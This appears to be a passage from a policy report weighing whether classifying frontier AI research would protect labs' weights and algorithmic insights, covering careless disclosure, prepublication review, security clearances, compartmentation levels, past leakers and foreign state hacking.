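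The habit was also common. One prosecutor said the State Department handled secrets so badly that charging Clinton would have meant charging "150 State Department people". An AI lab could easily develop the same habit. If a training run fails at 2 a.m. and the secure room is across town, engineers will be tempted to discuss the problem on their usual chat system and leave out the details they think are secret. Once everyone does this, it is hard to convince a jury that any one engineer is a criminal.

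People who handle secrets carelessly can still lose their jobs or clearances. Comey said he would make sure that an FBI employee who had done so went through a security disciplinary process (CNN, *Congressional Testimony of FBI Director Comey Continues*, 2016). He also said that such conduct would be "a very important consideration" in deciding whether someone was suitable for a clearance (CNN, *Live Coverage of FBI Director Comey's Testimony Before Congress*, 2016).

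In March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used his personal phone to send details of a coming attack in Yemen to two groups on Signal, a commercial messaging app. One group included a journalist whom another official had added by accident, and the other included Hegseth's wife and brother. The details came from a military email labeled "secret", according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth's Texts Exposed Sensitive Details on Yemen Strike* (2025).

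The Pentagon's inspector general found that Hegseth had sent the number of aircraft and their strike times over Signal two to four hours in advance (McBrien, *Pentagon Inspector General Releases Report on Hegseth's Signal Use*, 2025). This broke department rules against using a personal device for official business and an unapproved app for nonpublic information. But Hegseth had the authority to declassify the details, and said he had sent only what he judged to be unclassified or safe to declassify. The inspector general did not decide whether he had declassified them beforehand (OPB, *Pentagon watchdog finds Hegseth risked the safety of U.S. forces*, 2025). A Pentagon spokesman said the findings cleared him.

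An AI engineer could not use Hegseth's defense, because engineers cannot declassify anything. Cabinet members may also feel safer from prosecution than junior staff. Still, an FBI lawyer told investigators in the Clinton case that people had kept thousands of classified documents at home without facing charges. In both episodes, officials who worked with secrets every day sent messages in the more convenient way despite the Espionage Act.

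### Rules that apply before anyone is prosecuted

The daily routines of classification probably prevent more accidents than the criminal law does. Each time people open a document, a "Secret" heading reminds them that it is classified. Contractors must brief employees before giving them access and train them again every year. They must also report losses and "spills", in which someone puts classified information on an ordinary computer. Security staff can then trace the copies and delete them.

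The government can punish carelessness without a trial. Under the executive order on classification, an employee or contractor who negligently discloses classified information can face a reprimand, suspension or loss of access. The agency doesn't have to prove that the negligence was almost deliberate.

A company can discipline careless staff too, but an AI engineer who is fired today can often find work at another lab. If the government classified most frontier research, every leading lab would need cleared staff, and an engineer who lost a clearance might be shut out of all of them. Losing a clearance is a far more likely punishment than prison, and the risk of it would give engineers a strong reason to be careful.

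### Review before publication

Sales describes two versions of the nondisclosure agreement that people with security clearances sign with the government, both of which last for life. SF-312 is the basic version. SF-4414 is for people who see Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI), which is mostly material about intelligence sources and methods. People who sign SF-4414 must also let the government review their writings before publication, which normally takes 30 days.

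Two court cases established that the government can enforce such agreements. Victor Marchetti joined the CIA in 1955 and signed a promise not to reveal classified information. After resigning in 1969, he published a novel and several magazine articles that, according to the government, contained secrets. The government sued him for breach of contract, and a judge ordered him to submit future writings to the CIA. The Fourth Circuit upheld the order in *United States v. Marchetti* (1972). The ruling let authors challenge the CIA's decisions in court, but only by arguing that the information was not classified or was already public. Courts could not review whether officials had been right to classify it. In 1974 Marchetti and a coauthor published a book with blank spaces where the censors had removed passages.

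Frank Snepp, another CIA officer, had promised both to keep secrets and to submit his writings for review. He left the agency in 1976 and published a book about its work in Vietnam without showing it to the CIA first. The government conceded that the book contained no classified information, but in *Snepp v. United States* (1980) the Supreme Court held that he had still broken his agreement. The Court let the government take everything he earned from the book, including a $60,000 advance.

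The Court said that taking the profits was "swift and sure", and that the government would not have to reveal more secrets in court to prove that the book did harm. Three justices dissented, arguing that no statute or contract term authorized the penalty. Both current forms state that the government is entitled to any money earned from an unauthorized disclosure.

Prepublication review suits careless authors better than a criminal penalty does, because the author only has to remember to submit the manuscript, and a reviewer looks for secrets the author may not have recognized. A researcher who has included too much detail about a training method can then remove it before the paper is published.

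Review has limits for AI, however. It covers papers and prepared talks but not what the speaker says over dinner afterward. The lifelong duty to submit writings comes with SCI access, so an engineer cleared only for ordinary Secret material might not have it. Contractors do generally need approval before publishing anything about a classified contract. The loss of profits would matter little to most AI researchers, since conference papers earn no royalties. Reviewers would also need to understand the field well enough to spot an important insight in a few sentences.

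A company can also review its employees' papers and keep technical details out of them without the government's help. Its powers differ most from the government's after an employee leaves. A company that sued over a former employee's book under an ordinary NDA would usually have to show that the book contained confidential information, which the government did not have to show in Snepp's case. The Supreme Court's decision in that case relied partly on the CIA's need to reassure its secret sources and foreign partners, so a court might refuse to give a private employer a lifelong right to inspect everything a former engineer writes.

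Companies can try to deter former employees with the prospect of losing money, but this can backfire. OpenAI's exit agreements threatened departing staff with the loss of shares they had already earned if they criticized the company. OpenAI dropped the terms in 2024 after a public outcry.

### Clear rules and hidden mistakes

The best argument that classification would reduce careless disclosure is that it makes a vague duty definite. Many companies stamp "confidential" on trivial and important documents alike, so employees learn to ignore it. A Secret marking is rarer and comes with training, and mishandling the material could end a careless employee's career. People may change their habits even if prosecutors would never charge them with gross negligence. An engineer who has signed a promise to the government might stop discussing work at parties altogether, which would help protect the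 short insights that are easiest to let slip.

Classification markings prevent careless disclosure only if officials use them sparingly. Sales calls over-classification a "persistent problem" in government, and if officials mark routine AI research Secret, engineers will learn to ignore the label. The line between classified and public information is especially hard to draw in AI, because a classified method may be a small change to a published one. A researcher who knows both versions may not remember which details came from the classified one. Even the agencies whose information appeared in Clinton's emails disagreed about whether some of it should be classified.

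Fear of punishment may also lead people to hide their mistakes. An engineer who accidentally uploads a classified file can limit the damage by reporting it at once, but could lose a clearance for doing so. Section 793(f) punishes failure to report a loss, though only if the engineer knows about it and investigators can prove that. An engineer who thinks nobody has noticed may quietly delete the file instead. When Claude Code leaked, copies spread within hours, so even a day's delay can make a leak impossible to contain.

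Research in hospitals suggests that fear discourages people from reporting mistakes. In the 1990s Amy Edmondson compared nursing teams and found that the ones with better leadership reported more medication errors, apparently because their nurses were less afraid to admit them. American aviation regulators usually waive the fine or suspension for a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days, provided that it did not involve a crime or an accident. A classified AI program could likewise protect engineers who promptly report their own mistakes, while keeping the penalties for those who conceal them.

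## What do clearances and need-to-know rules add to what a company can do itself?

Security clearances and need-to-know rules may protect secrets better than the threat of prison. A clearance investigation can stop an untrustworthy person from seeing the secret, and need-to-know rules limit how much any one person can give away. But companies also check their staff and restrict access, so classification adds only what a company cannot or would not do itself.

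### How a person gets a clearance

A person can apply for a clearance only if a federal agency or a cleared contractor sponsors them, according to a RAND study of government vetting. Before a private AI lab could sponsor its own employees, it would therefore need a facility clearance, the government's finding that a company can be trusted with classified material. Officials look at a company's foreign owners and investors before granting one, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have taken money from funds linked to foreign governments.

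The applicant fills in Standard Form 86 (SF-86), a questionnaire of more than 100 pages. It asks about homes and jobs over the past ten years, relatives, foreign contacts and travel, debts, arrests, drug use and some kinds of mental health treatment. Lying on the form is a federal crime that carries up to five years in prison.

Investigators, most of whom work for the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), then compare the answers with police, court and credit records. For a Top Secret clearance, they also interview the applicant and people who know them, such as neighbors and colleagues.

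Officials judge the results against 13 government-wide guidelines, which cover subjects including loyalty to the United States, foreign influence, money problems, drug and alcohol use, criminal conduct and past mishandling of protected information. A debt or a foreign relative does not automatically disqualify anyone. Officials consider how serious and how recent a problem is and whether a foreign government could exploit it, but they must refuse the clearance if they are still in doubt.

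The CIA, the NSA and some other agencies also require a polygraph test. The National Research Council concluded in 2003 that polygraphs were too inaccurate for screening employees. The CIA officer Aldrich Ames passed two while he was spying for Moscow.

Clearance holders must report foreign travel and close, continuing contacts with foreigners. They used to go five to ten years between in-depth reviews, according to Intelligence Community News' *Closing Insider Threat Gaps*, and in June 2018 the government had a backlog of more than 725,000 investigations. It has since moved to "continuous vetting", in which computers regularly search criminal, financial and other records and alert officials to anything new.

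### Eight months for a Top Secret clearance

Getting a clearance is slow for employees of private companies. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, gives the latest time for a first Top Secret clearance as 243 days, with 20 to start the case, 97 to investigate and 126 to reach a decision. A first Secret clearance takes 197 days. Both times have risen since the first quarter of the 2026 fiscal year, when they were 227 and 156 days (ClearanceJobs, *How long does it take to get a clearance*, 2026). The earlier figures count only the fastest 90% of cases, so some applicants waited longer.

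The Performance Accountability Council (PAC), which oversees federal vetting reform, gives a more favorable account because it measures only the investigation. PAC's *QPR Legacy Metrics (FY26 Q3)* (2026) reports that the time to investigate high-risk cases, which include Top Secret clearances, fell from 157 days to 60. But for company staff, the clearance decision now takes longer than the investigation, so faster investigations can remove only part of the delay.

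All such figures may be unreliable. GAO, Congress's audit agency, found that 86% of the timeliness data it analyzed was inaccurate, and that a third of it was off by 20% or more.

During an eight-month wait for a new employee's clearance, the computing power that language models need could halve, at the rate of algorithmic improvement that RAND reports. An insight that stays valuable for only weeks would be worthless by the time the employee saw it. Officials can grant an interim clearance after some early checks, but the employee then sees secrets before the investigation is complete.

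### What a private employer cannot copy

According to *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an ordinary commercial background check covers only criminal records and past employment. These checks can fail badly, as when North Korean operatives used stolen identities and AI-generated photographs to get remote technology jobs at American companies.

A lab could vet its staff much better on its own. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes a private version of the clearance system, drafted with help from security staff at several labs. Every job would fall into one of five tiers. All employees would fill in a "Private SF-86", and those in the top two tiers would also be interviewed, along with their references. Staff from the third tier up would report foreign contacts, and those from the fourth tier up would also give notice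 of travel. The lab would rescreen everyone every 13 to 18 months. But Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting "inherently limited" and doubt that it would be enough against the most capable foreign states.

A company's biggest handicap in vetting applicants is its lack of intelligence files. The government can check whether an applicant's name, relatives or business partners appear in secret reports about a foreign spy service, but no commercial database contains that information. Companies also usually cannot search the FBI's criminal records unless a law gives their industry access, so they rely on court records and commercial databases.

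Some checks are illegal for a private employer. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most companies from using lie detectors to screen staff. Federal law also generally forbids an employer to reject a permanent resident for not being a citizen, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires citizenship. A clearance requirement can provide that exception.

California law makes it hard to investigate job candidates secretly, and most frontier labs have their headquarters there. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explains that an employer who hires an outside firm to investigate a candidate's background must describe the inquiry, get written permission and let the candidate ask for a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these rules can prevent companies from checking for foreign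 influence. A spy could use the report to learn what the company suspects.

Someone who lies to an employer about a foreign contact will probably lose the job, but someone who tells the same lie on an SF-86 can go to prison. Government vetting is therefore stronger partly because of a criminal penalty, though that penalty is for lying, not for disclosure.

The government could provide most of these checks without classifying anything. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by the RAND researcher Sella Nevo, proposes that federal agencies design screening for AI staff with sensitive access. It cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a precedent for the changes to employment law this may require. Federal law requires FBI fingerprint checks for people who enter nuclear power plants unescorted, most of whom never need a clearance. Gekker and colleagues suggest "clearance-like" investigations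 that would include some steps of the clearance process, such as checks for links to foreign intelligence, but would not end in a formal clearance.

In June 2026, a presidential memorandum (NSPM-11) directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to help willing AI companies secure their most advanced models, including by helping to vet staff. Just Security points out that the government could keep the sensitive findings and send the company only a recommendation, which would avoid part of the problem with California's law. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) also lists access to government vetting as a voluntary option. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, goes further, proposing mandatory federal clearances for staff who work on high-risk models and a new classification system for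 the models and the methods used to build them.

Experts see other security measures as more urgent than better vetting. Gekker and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and specialists to rank ways of improving AI security. Government background checks ranked tenth for cost-effectiveness and outside the top ten for importance.

### Need-to-know at five levels

Vetting is meant to select trustworthy people, and need-to-know rules limit the damage when someone untrustworthy gets through. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues offer the most detailed plan for applying such rules to AI secrets. They list 44 ways to steal an algorithmic insight. Thirty-eight come from an earlier RAND report on model weights, and six are particular to insights, such as drawing out an employee in conversation, learning from a former employee or reading a screen over someone's shoulder.

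Attackers have so many ways in that a company cannot protect its insights by guarding a few files. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore base their plan on compartmentation, dividing information so that few people hold all the parts of a secret. Each of their five security levels includes all the measures of the levels below it and is designed to stop a more capable attacker.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main rules on people and access |
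|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Basic security, with no compartments |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Informal need-to-know sharing, security training, exit procedures for departing staff |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Code-named compartments with access lists and their own NDAs, screening of new staff, software that looks for unusual behavior |
| 4 | Routine operations by the leading state hackers and spy services | Separate encryption keys for each compartment, two-person access to the most sensitive insights, travel limits, reporting of risky relationships |
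| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Isolated buildings, staff who work in only one compartment, cleared personnel or an equivalent, no remote work |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the levels with an imaginary researcher, Dr. Chen, who chooses training data. She needs to know how another team's secret training recipe responds to different kinds of data. At a lab with no compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and Chen downloads it to her laptop.

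At level 2, the head of the other team gives Chen a summary that answers her question but leaves out the recipe. At level 3, the recipe belongs to a compartment called ALPINE. Someone with access to ALPINE writes the summary, and software records the transfer and raises an alert because the two teams have never exchanged material. At level 4, two members of ALPINE must approve the request, and the summary carries a hidden marker that would identify Chen's copy if it leaked.

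At level 5, Chen does not know who works in ALPINE. She sends her question through an administrative office, and two people hand over the answer in person on a storage device. A spy who recruited Chen could get the complete recipe from her if her lab had no compartments, but at most a summary if it were at level 2 or above.

A company can apply most of these controls itself. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think an ordinary business can reach level 3, since defense contractors and firms in other regulated industries already work at that level. They think a developer might need the government's help to reach levels 4 and 5, especially with vetting to government standards and with isolated buildings that can take years to plan, build and accredit.

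Only one of the ten measures they add at level 5 involves security clearances, and they would accept an equivalent check. They include it to guard against planted operatives, people whom a foreign intelligence service has trained and sent to get jobs at the lab. Compartments limit what an operative can steal but do little to identify one. Government vetting is a more direct defense, though Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call it imperfect. Clearances therefore add most against the rarest and most dangerous kind of insider, and much less against an employee who passes every check and later becomes angry or greedy.

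### What the labs already do

Some AI companies have already adopted parts of this system. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had introduced "information tenting", which limited how many staff knew about new algorithms and products. While OpenAI was developing its o1 model, employees could discuss it in shared offices only with others on the project. The company also kept some technology on computers with no outside connection, required fingerprint scans to enter certain rooms, and blocked unapproved internet connections.

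Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had more than 100 security controls to protect the weights of its most capable models. It required two people to authorize access to the weights. It also limited how fast data could leave its systems, so that a thief would need a long time to copy such a large file.

These measures resemble parts of RAND's levels 3 and 4, and neither company needed classification to adopt them. But a company can relax its own rules when they become inconvenient. An organization that handles classified information must run an insider-threat program, and Pistillo and colleagues point out that the government monitors what users do on all its classified networks. Nevo argues that competition discourages labs from taking such measures voluntarily, because a lab that spends heavily on security falls behind rivals that don't.

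Classification would make strict security compulsory for every lab that held the secrets, which could matter more than any single check in the clearance process. Congress could achieve much the same with a law that set security standards and let a regulator inspect labs, another option that Mitch and colleagues describe.

### Four leakers who held clearances

Clearances and need-to-know rules have failed in some famous cases. Chelsea Manning, Edward Snowden, Joshua Schulte and Jack Teixeira all held Top Secret clearances, and official reviews show how each of them got access to so much classified material.

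Manning was a 22-year-old Army intelligence analyst in Iraq. After the September 11 attacks, the government had decided that agencies should share more information, and the State Department opened its diplomatic cables to users of the military's Secret network. So Manning could download more than 250,000 cables, most of which had nothing to do with Iraq, and copy them onto a disc. Pentagon reviews in 2010 found that units in the field relied too much on removable discs and drives, and that the military had little ability to detect unusual behavior on its classified networks. Manning's supervisor had written memos about the analyst's emotional problems but admitted he had not passed them to commanders.

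Snowden managed computer systems for the NSA as a contractor in Hawaii. The House intelligence committee reported in 2016 that he had removed about 1.5 million documents and used his administrator privileges to search his colleagues' personal drives. The CIA, his former employer, had added unfavorable information about him to a shared clearance database in 2009, but the NSA had already checked the database and did not learn of the new entry.

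The NSA tightened its rules afterward. Anne Neuberger, who became the agency's chief risk officer, told AI Frontiers that the NSA began to treat every employee as a possible risk (*Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, 2025). Two people now have to approve decisions that involve sensitive data or high-risk tasks. But the Pentagon's inspector general found in 2016 that the NSA had still not effectively reduced the number of people with special access to its systems.

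Schulte wrote hacking tools for the CIA. After WikiLeaks published the tools in 2017, an internal CIA task force called his unit's daily security practices "woefully lax". Most of the sensitive tools were not in compartments, staff shared administrator passwords, and there were no effective controls on removable drives. The CIA learned of the theft only when WikiLeaks announced it, about a year after the files were taken. The task force blamed a culture that put building new tools ahead of protecting them. Critics such as Aschenbrenner have made the same criticism of AI labs.

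Teixeira maintained computers at an Air National Guard base in Massachusetts. He needed a Top Secret clearance to work on the network but had no need to read the intelligence on it. According to the Air Force inspector general's 2023 report, the unit still invited technical staff to intelligence briefings so they would understand the purpose of their work. Colleagues saw him reading intelligence reports and writing notes from them. His superiors told him to stop, but some failed to tell security officials everything they knew. The inspector general concluded that a proper report could have ended the leaks several months earlier.

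Before Teixeira got his clearance, investigators had also learned that his high school had suspended him over remarks about guns and homemade bombs. They approved him anyway, and nobody told his unit.

Need-to-know rules officially applied to all four, but the computers did not enforce them well enough. Enforcing such rules requires access controls, logs and reports from colleagues, none of which depends on classification.

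Three of the four also had technical jobs that gave them wide access to computer systems. An AI lab has many people in similar jobs, such as the engineers who keep its training clusters running. They may be able to open thousands of research memos that they never have to read for their work.

### Successes are hard to see

Famous leaks give a biased picture of how well clearances and need-to-know rules work, because the public doesn't hear about would-be spies who never got the job or secrets that were kept. About four million Americans are eligible for access to classified information, and only a tiny share are ever known to leak or spy. Vetting can explain only part of that, since most people would have been honest anyway.

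Glenn Duffie Shriver's case shows what vetting can achieve. Chinese intelligence officers paid Shriver, a young American who had studied in Shanghai, about $70,000 while he tried to get a job with the State Department or the CIA. He hid the payments on his CIA application. Agents arrested him in 2010, during the final stage of his screening, and a judge sentenced him to four years in prison. The public record does not show whether the screening exposed him or the government already knew about him from another source. A private lab screening him would have found only that he was a graduate who spoke Chinese and had a clean record.

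Some evidence suggests that such cases are not unique. *The Washington Post* reported in 2013 on secret budget documents leaked by Snowden, in which the CIA described a group of job applicants whose backgrounds had raised questions. According to the documents, about one in five had significant links to terrorists or hostile intelligence services.

Compartmentation has successes too. The Air Force flew the F-117 stealth aircraft for seven years before releasing a picture in 1988, although thousands of people had worked on the program. Outsiders knew that such an aircraft existed, but model makers and journalists who guessed at its shape got it wrong.

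The newer parts of the system are hard to judge. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reports that companies with cleared staff have asked the government for more data on how it handles and resolves alerts. Without that data, outsiders cannot tell whether the alerts catch dangerous people or mostly flag unpaid bills. Agencies may also fail to act on what they find. *Dozens of federal immigration employees stayed in sensitive positions despite security concerns* (Newhouse, 2026) describes a report by the Homeland Security Department's inspector general. The department denies that the employees held national security posts for years without proper vetting.

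### The effect on foreign researchers

The government normally gives clearances only to citizens. In rare cases it grants a noncitizen limited access, at most to Secret information. If it classified frontier research, many of the people now doing that research would have to stop.

Nobody has published the share of foreign researchers at each lab. The best substitute is an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cited by Just Security, that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 had been born or educated abroad. Not all of them would lose access, because many have become American citizens. The share at the very top may be higher. When Meta introduced its new superintelligence lab in June 2025, it named eleven researchers joining it. According to *The New York Times*, all eleven were immigrants who had studied abroad, and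 seven came from China.

Citizenship does not guarantee a clearance either. Foreign influence is one of the 13 guidelines, so a naturalized American with parents in Beijing may face a longer investigation and perhaps a refusal. AI Frontiers suggests that checks might be impossible to complete for a large fraction of the people a secret government AI project would want to hire.

In June 2026, the Commerce Department required a license to give any foreign person access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide, and its own foreign employees lost access too. The government lifted the order after 18 days. Classification would exclude people for much longer. It would also exclude more of them, because clearance rules, unlike export law, do not treat permanent residents like citizens.

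Excluding these researchers could also cause the losses that the government wants to prevent. A scientist who loses access still remembers the lab's methods. If that scientist can no longer find work in the United States, a lab in another country may make an offer. Just Security notes that China already recruits leading researchers through state programs. The Espionage Act might deter the scientist from revealing the old methods, but the scientist could lawfully move abroad and invent new ones there.

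The security argument for the exclusion is that a foreign government can pressure its citizens through their families. But Manning, Snowden, Schulte, Teixeira and Ames were all born in the United States. Just Security recommends judging people by their contacts and conduct, as American arms-export rules already do for some foreign employees, and reserving the strictest checks for the few who can move model weights or disable a model's safeguards.

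### How much would research slow down?

Secrecy also slows down the people who do get clearances. At the top of RAND's scale, researchers could work only in approved buildings, might have to live on the site, and could not have access to two of the most sensitive compartments at once. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider that last rule especially hard on AI research, which often advances when someone combines ideas from different areas. Chen, for example, would get an answer to her question but never see the detail that might have given her a better idea.

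The specialists they consulted largely agreed that such measures would be expensive and that strong security required them, but disagreed about whether the benefits were worth the cost. Gekker and colleagues add that overly strict rules can make a lab depend on a few approved people and deter talented recruits. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, told AI Frontiers that engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would join a startup instead.

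Nevo replied in the same article that the strictest rules would affect only small groups, because most employees never need to read the full weights of a frontier model. This is a good answer for weights but a less convincing one for algorithmic insights, because the researchers who improve a training method have to know what it is, and the engineers who run it may have to as well. A lab could restrict its weights to a few dozen cleared people with little disruption, but restricting its best ideas in the same way would change how most of its researchers work.

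## Does classification protect against hacking by foreign states?

A foreign intelligence service can steal an AI lab's secrets without an employee's help by hacking into the lab's network from abroad and copying the files. Classification exposes the hackers to heavier criminal penalties and requires the lab to keep the secrets on approved computers in approved buildings. The penalties do little against hackers who stay abroad, but the storage rules can prevent the theft.

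### Hackers beyond arrest

On paper, American law already covers foreign hackers. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to attacks on American computers from anywhere in the world. In 1985 a federal judge held that the Espionage Act also applies to foreigners who act outside the United States. The defendant, Alfred Zehe, was an East German physicist accused of obtaining American naval secrets in Mexico and East Germany. He faced trial only because agents arrested him when he came to Boston for a conference.

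Hackers can work without entering the United States. Russia and China have no extradition treaties with it and forbid the extradition of their own citizens. Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor, wrote in 2014 that courts disagreed about whether foreign officials were immune from prosecution, though he thought they probably were not. He also thought prosecutors would struggle to prove their case at trial without revealing a good deal about how the United States spies on China.

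A first offender could face five extra years in prison for hacking classified information, but this adds almost nothing to the expected penalty. If the chance of punishment is one in a thousand, the extra five years add less than two days to the expected sentence.

Hackers and their accomplices are sometimes arrested abroad. Su Bin, a Chinese businessman living in Canada, told two hackers in China which American aerospace companies and engineers to target, and they took data on the C-17 military transport plane from Boeing. The hackers stayed in China, but Canadian police arrested Su in 2014, and an American judge later sentenced him to 46 months in prison. In 2025 Italian police arrested Xu Zewei in Milan on American charges that he had stolen Covid-19 research for Chinese intelligence. An indictment can therefore confine a hacker to a few countries, which matters to someone who hopes to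 work or take holidays abroad.

### A decade of indictments

The United States has prosecuted foreign state hackers. In May 2014 David Hickton, then the US Attorney in Pittsburgh, charged five Chinese army officers with breaking into American companies. CyberWire's *A ten-year retrospective on the monumental cyberespionage indictment* calls these the first criminal charges against known state actors for hacking. *Persistent Enforcement* (2020), by Garrett Hinck and Tim Maurer, counts 23 further sets of charges, against people from China, Russia, North Korea, Iran and Syria.

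At first the policy seemed to work. In September 2015 President Xi Jinping promised President Obama that China would not knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for the benefit of its companies. Reported thefts then fell, and the security analyst James Lewis credited the indictments with "an amazing effect in China".

Goldsmith and Williams (2018), in *The Failure of the United States' Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy*, concluded the opposite. Several of the thefts that prosecutors charged in 2017 and 2018 took place after Xi's promise. Goldsmith and Williams thought the apparent fall in hacking was more likely because Chinese hackers had become better at hiding and Xi had cracked down on officials who hacked for private gain. *Attribution by Indictment* cites a newspaper report that China moved its commercial hacking from the army to a civilian agency after the 2014 charges.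 If that is right, the charges may have changed who did the hacking more than how much of it there was.

Goldsmith and Williams also argued that indictments can do harm. When the government publicizes a huge theft and nobody goes to prison, other countries learn that stealing from American companies is safe. They acknowledged that secret retaliation might have achieved more than the public could see.

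WABE's *Charges Against Chinese Hackers Are Now Common. Why Don't They Deter Cyberattacks?* reports that the Justice Department kept bringing charges, including against at least a dozen people and companies in 2018. In 2020 the department charged Chinese hackers with stealing the records of the credit bureau Equifax, but Brookings' *The dubious strategy of indicting the Chinese Equifax hackers* judged that they would almost certainly never appear in an American court. In 2024 American officials said that Chinese hackers had broken into at least nine telecommunications companies.

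Classifying AI research could even weaken one diplomatic argument against stealing it. Xi Jinping's 2015 promise on hacking covered theft for commercial advantage, but not spying on another government's secrets, which most countries do, including the United States. After hackers took millions of personnel files from the American government, James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, said the United States would not have hesitated to do the same. If the United States classified a lab's training methods, China could reply that stealing them was ordinary espionage.

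### Rules for classified computers

Government security officials must approve a contractor's computers, building and operating plan before the contractor can store classified files. The Pentagon has separate networks for Secret information and Top Secret intelligence, and neither is open to the internet. Their traffic may share cables with other traffic, but NSA-approved devices encrypt it before it leaves a secure building.

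For the most sensitive information, the building is part of the defense. The standards for secure rooms cover walls, locks, alarms and soundproofing. Staff leave their phones outside, and guards or cameras control the doors. Some rooms need shielding because electronic equipment gives off faint signals that a nearby spy can sometimes read.

Isolating a network from the internet removes the easiest way in, because someone in Shanghai who has stolen an engineer's password cannot use it to log in remotely. To reach the network, a foreign intelligence service must get something or someone inside, perhaps by recruiting an employee, tampering with equipment before delivery or infecting a portable drive. These methods all take longer than sending a phishing email, and they put people at risk of arrest.

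### RAND's security levels for weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) provides a five-level scale for comparing these rules with what AI labs do. RAND's researchers interviewed more than 30 experts, including government security specialists and staff at frontier labs. The levels match the five groups of attackers in the later scale for algorithmic insights and are cumulative in the same way.

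RAND ties the higher levels to existing government standards, which makes it possible to see where classified-style protection begins.

| Level | Main measures for weights | Government standard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic encryption, access controls and logs | None for secret information |
| 2 | Weights kept only on servers, with a log of every sensitive use | None for secret information |
| 3 | Access only through software that makes copying difficult, two independent layers of security | Rules for contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified government data |
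| 4 | Isolated storage, hardware that limits how fast data can leave, four independent layers | Rules for cloud services that hold the government's most sensitive unclassified data |
| 5 | A completely isolated network, supervised entry for everyone, eight independent layers | Protection equivalent to that for Top Secret intelligence |

Only level 5 is comparable to the rules for Top Secret material. Level 4 should stop most routine operations by leading state hackers, who can each mount more than a hundred a year. The government standard used as its benchmark is for unclassified data. A lab could therefore improve its defenses a great deal before it came close to meeting the rules for classified systems.

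RAND concluded in 2024 that no lab could yet reach level 5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. It also thought that off-the-shelf products could not protect an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

The experts agreed about the lower levels but not the top ones. Some thought level 3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They also disagreed about whether a lab had to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people or fewer.

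Labs may not yet fully meet even the lower security levels. In *Security*, a talk given after RAND's report came out, a speaker from the group that drafted the SL5 standard said that labs sometimes still stored weights on researchers' own machines and laptops, a practice that Level 2 already rules out.

#### What has changed since 2024

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scale to algorithmic insights in July 2026. A few months earlier, Thiergart and colleagues had turned level 5 into a draft standard, focusing on the parts that take years to build. They want labs to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so.

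The draft describes an isolated network for developing, training and using models inside the company. The network contains smaller "weight enclaves", each in a single building, which run only code staff have tested and approved. It can link several sites, but the data must pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one device does not expose the data.

A physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave is meant to protect the weights even if every other measure fails. Suppose a model's weights take up two terabytes and the connection allows out 100 kilobytes a second:

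2,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 100,000 bytes per second = 20,000,000 seconds

Limiting how fast data can leave a lab's network helps protect a model's weights because they are so large. A thief would need about 231 days to copy the whole file, which gives the lab plenty of time to notice. But the same thief could copy a ten-page memo explaining a training method in under a second, because it takes up only about 30 kilobytes as plain text.

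It would also be expensive. Labs increasingly train one model across several sites, and the computers must exchange large amounts of data during training. The draft would require any transfer above an enclave's limit to be carried on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues admit that this might make such training impractical.

### What hackers have reached

#### The 2008 infection

Isolation has failed before. In 2008 someone put an infected flash drive into a US military laptop in the Middle East, and the malicious program, later known as Agent.btz, spread through both unclassified and classified networks. In 2010 William Lynn, then the deputy defense secretary, blamed the attack on a foreign intelligence agency and called it the most significant breach of American military computers ever.

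The program still had to send its findings to its makers. It could have done this directly from an internet-connected computer, but on an isolated one it depended on somebody carrying another drive back to a connected machine. The Pentagon has never said publicly whether any secrets escaped this way. It banned portable drives for more than a year.

#### The theft of clearance records

In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management, which then handled most background investigations, announced that hackers had stolen records on about 22 million people. American officials attributed the theft to China. The files included SF-86 questionnaires and the fingerprints of 5.6 million people.

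The theft shows a danger in giving more people clearances, though not that the rules for classified systems failed, because OPM kept these files on unclassified systems. If thousands of AI engineers applied for clearances, the government would hold a list of the people who know the most valuable secrets, along with the information a foreign intelligence service would need to recruit or blackmail them. A different agency now runs most background investigations, but it still has to store applicants' answers.

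#### Contractors' ordinary networks

Some of the most damaging known thefts of military technology have also come from unclassified networks. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2009 that hackers had copied several terabytes of data on the F-35 fighter. They did not get the most sensitive designs, which contractors kept on computers without an internet connection.

In early 2018 Chinese hackers took 614 gigabytes of data from a contractor for a Navy research center in Rhode Island, according to *The Washington Post*. The files included plans for a new submarine-launched anti-ship missile. The files were on an unclassified network, although officials said the material could be considered classified when taken together.

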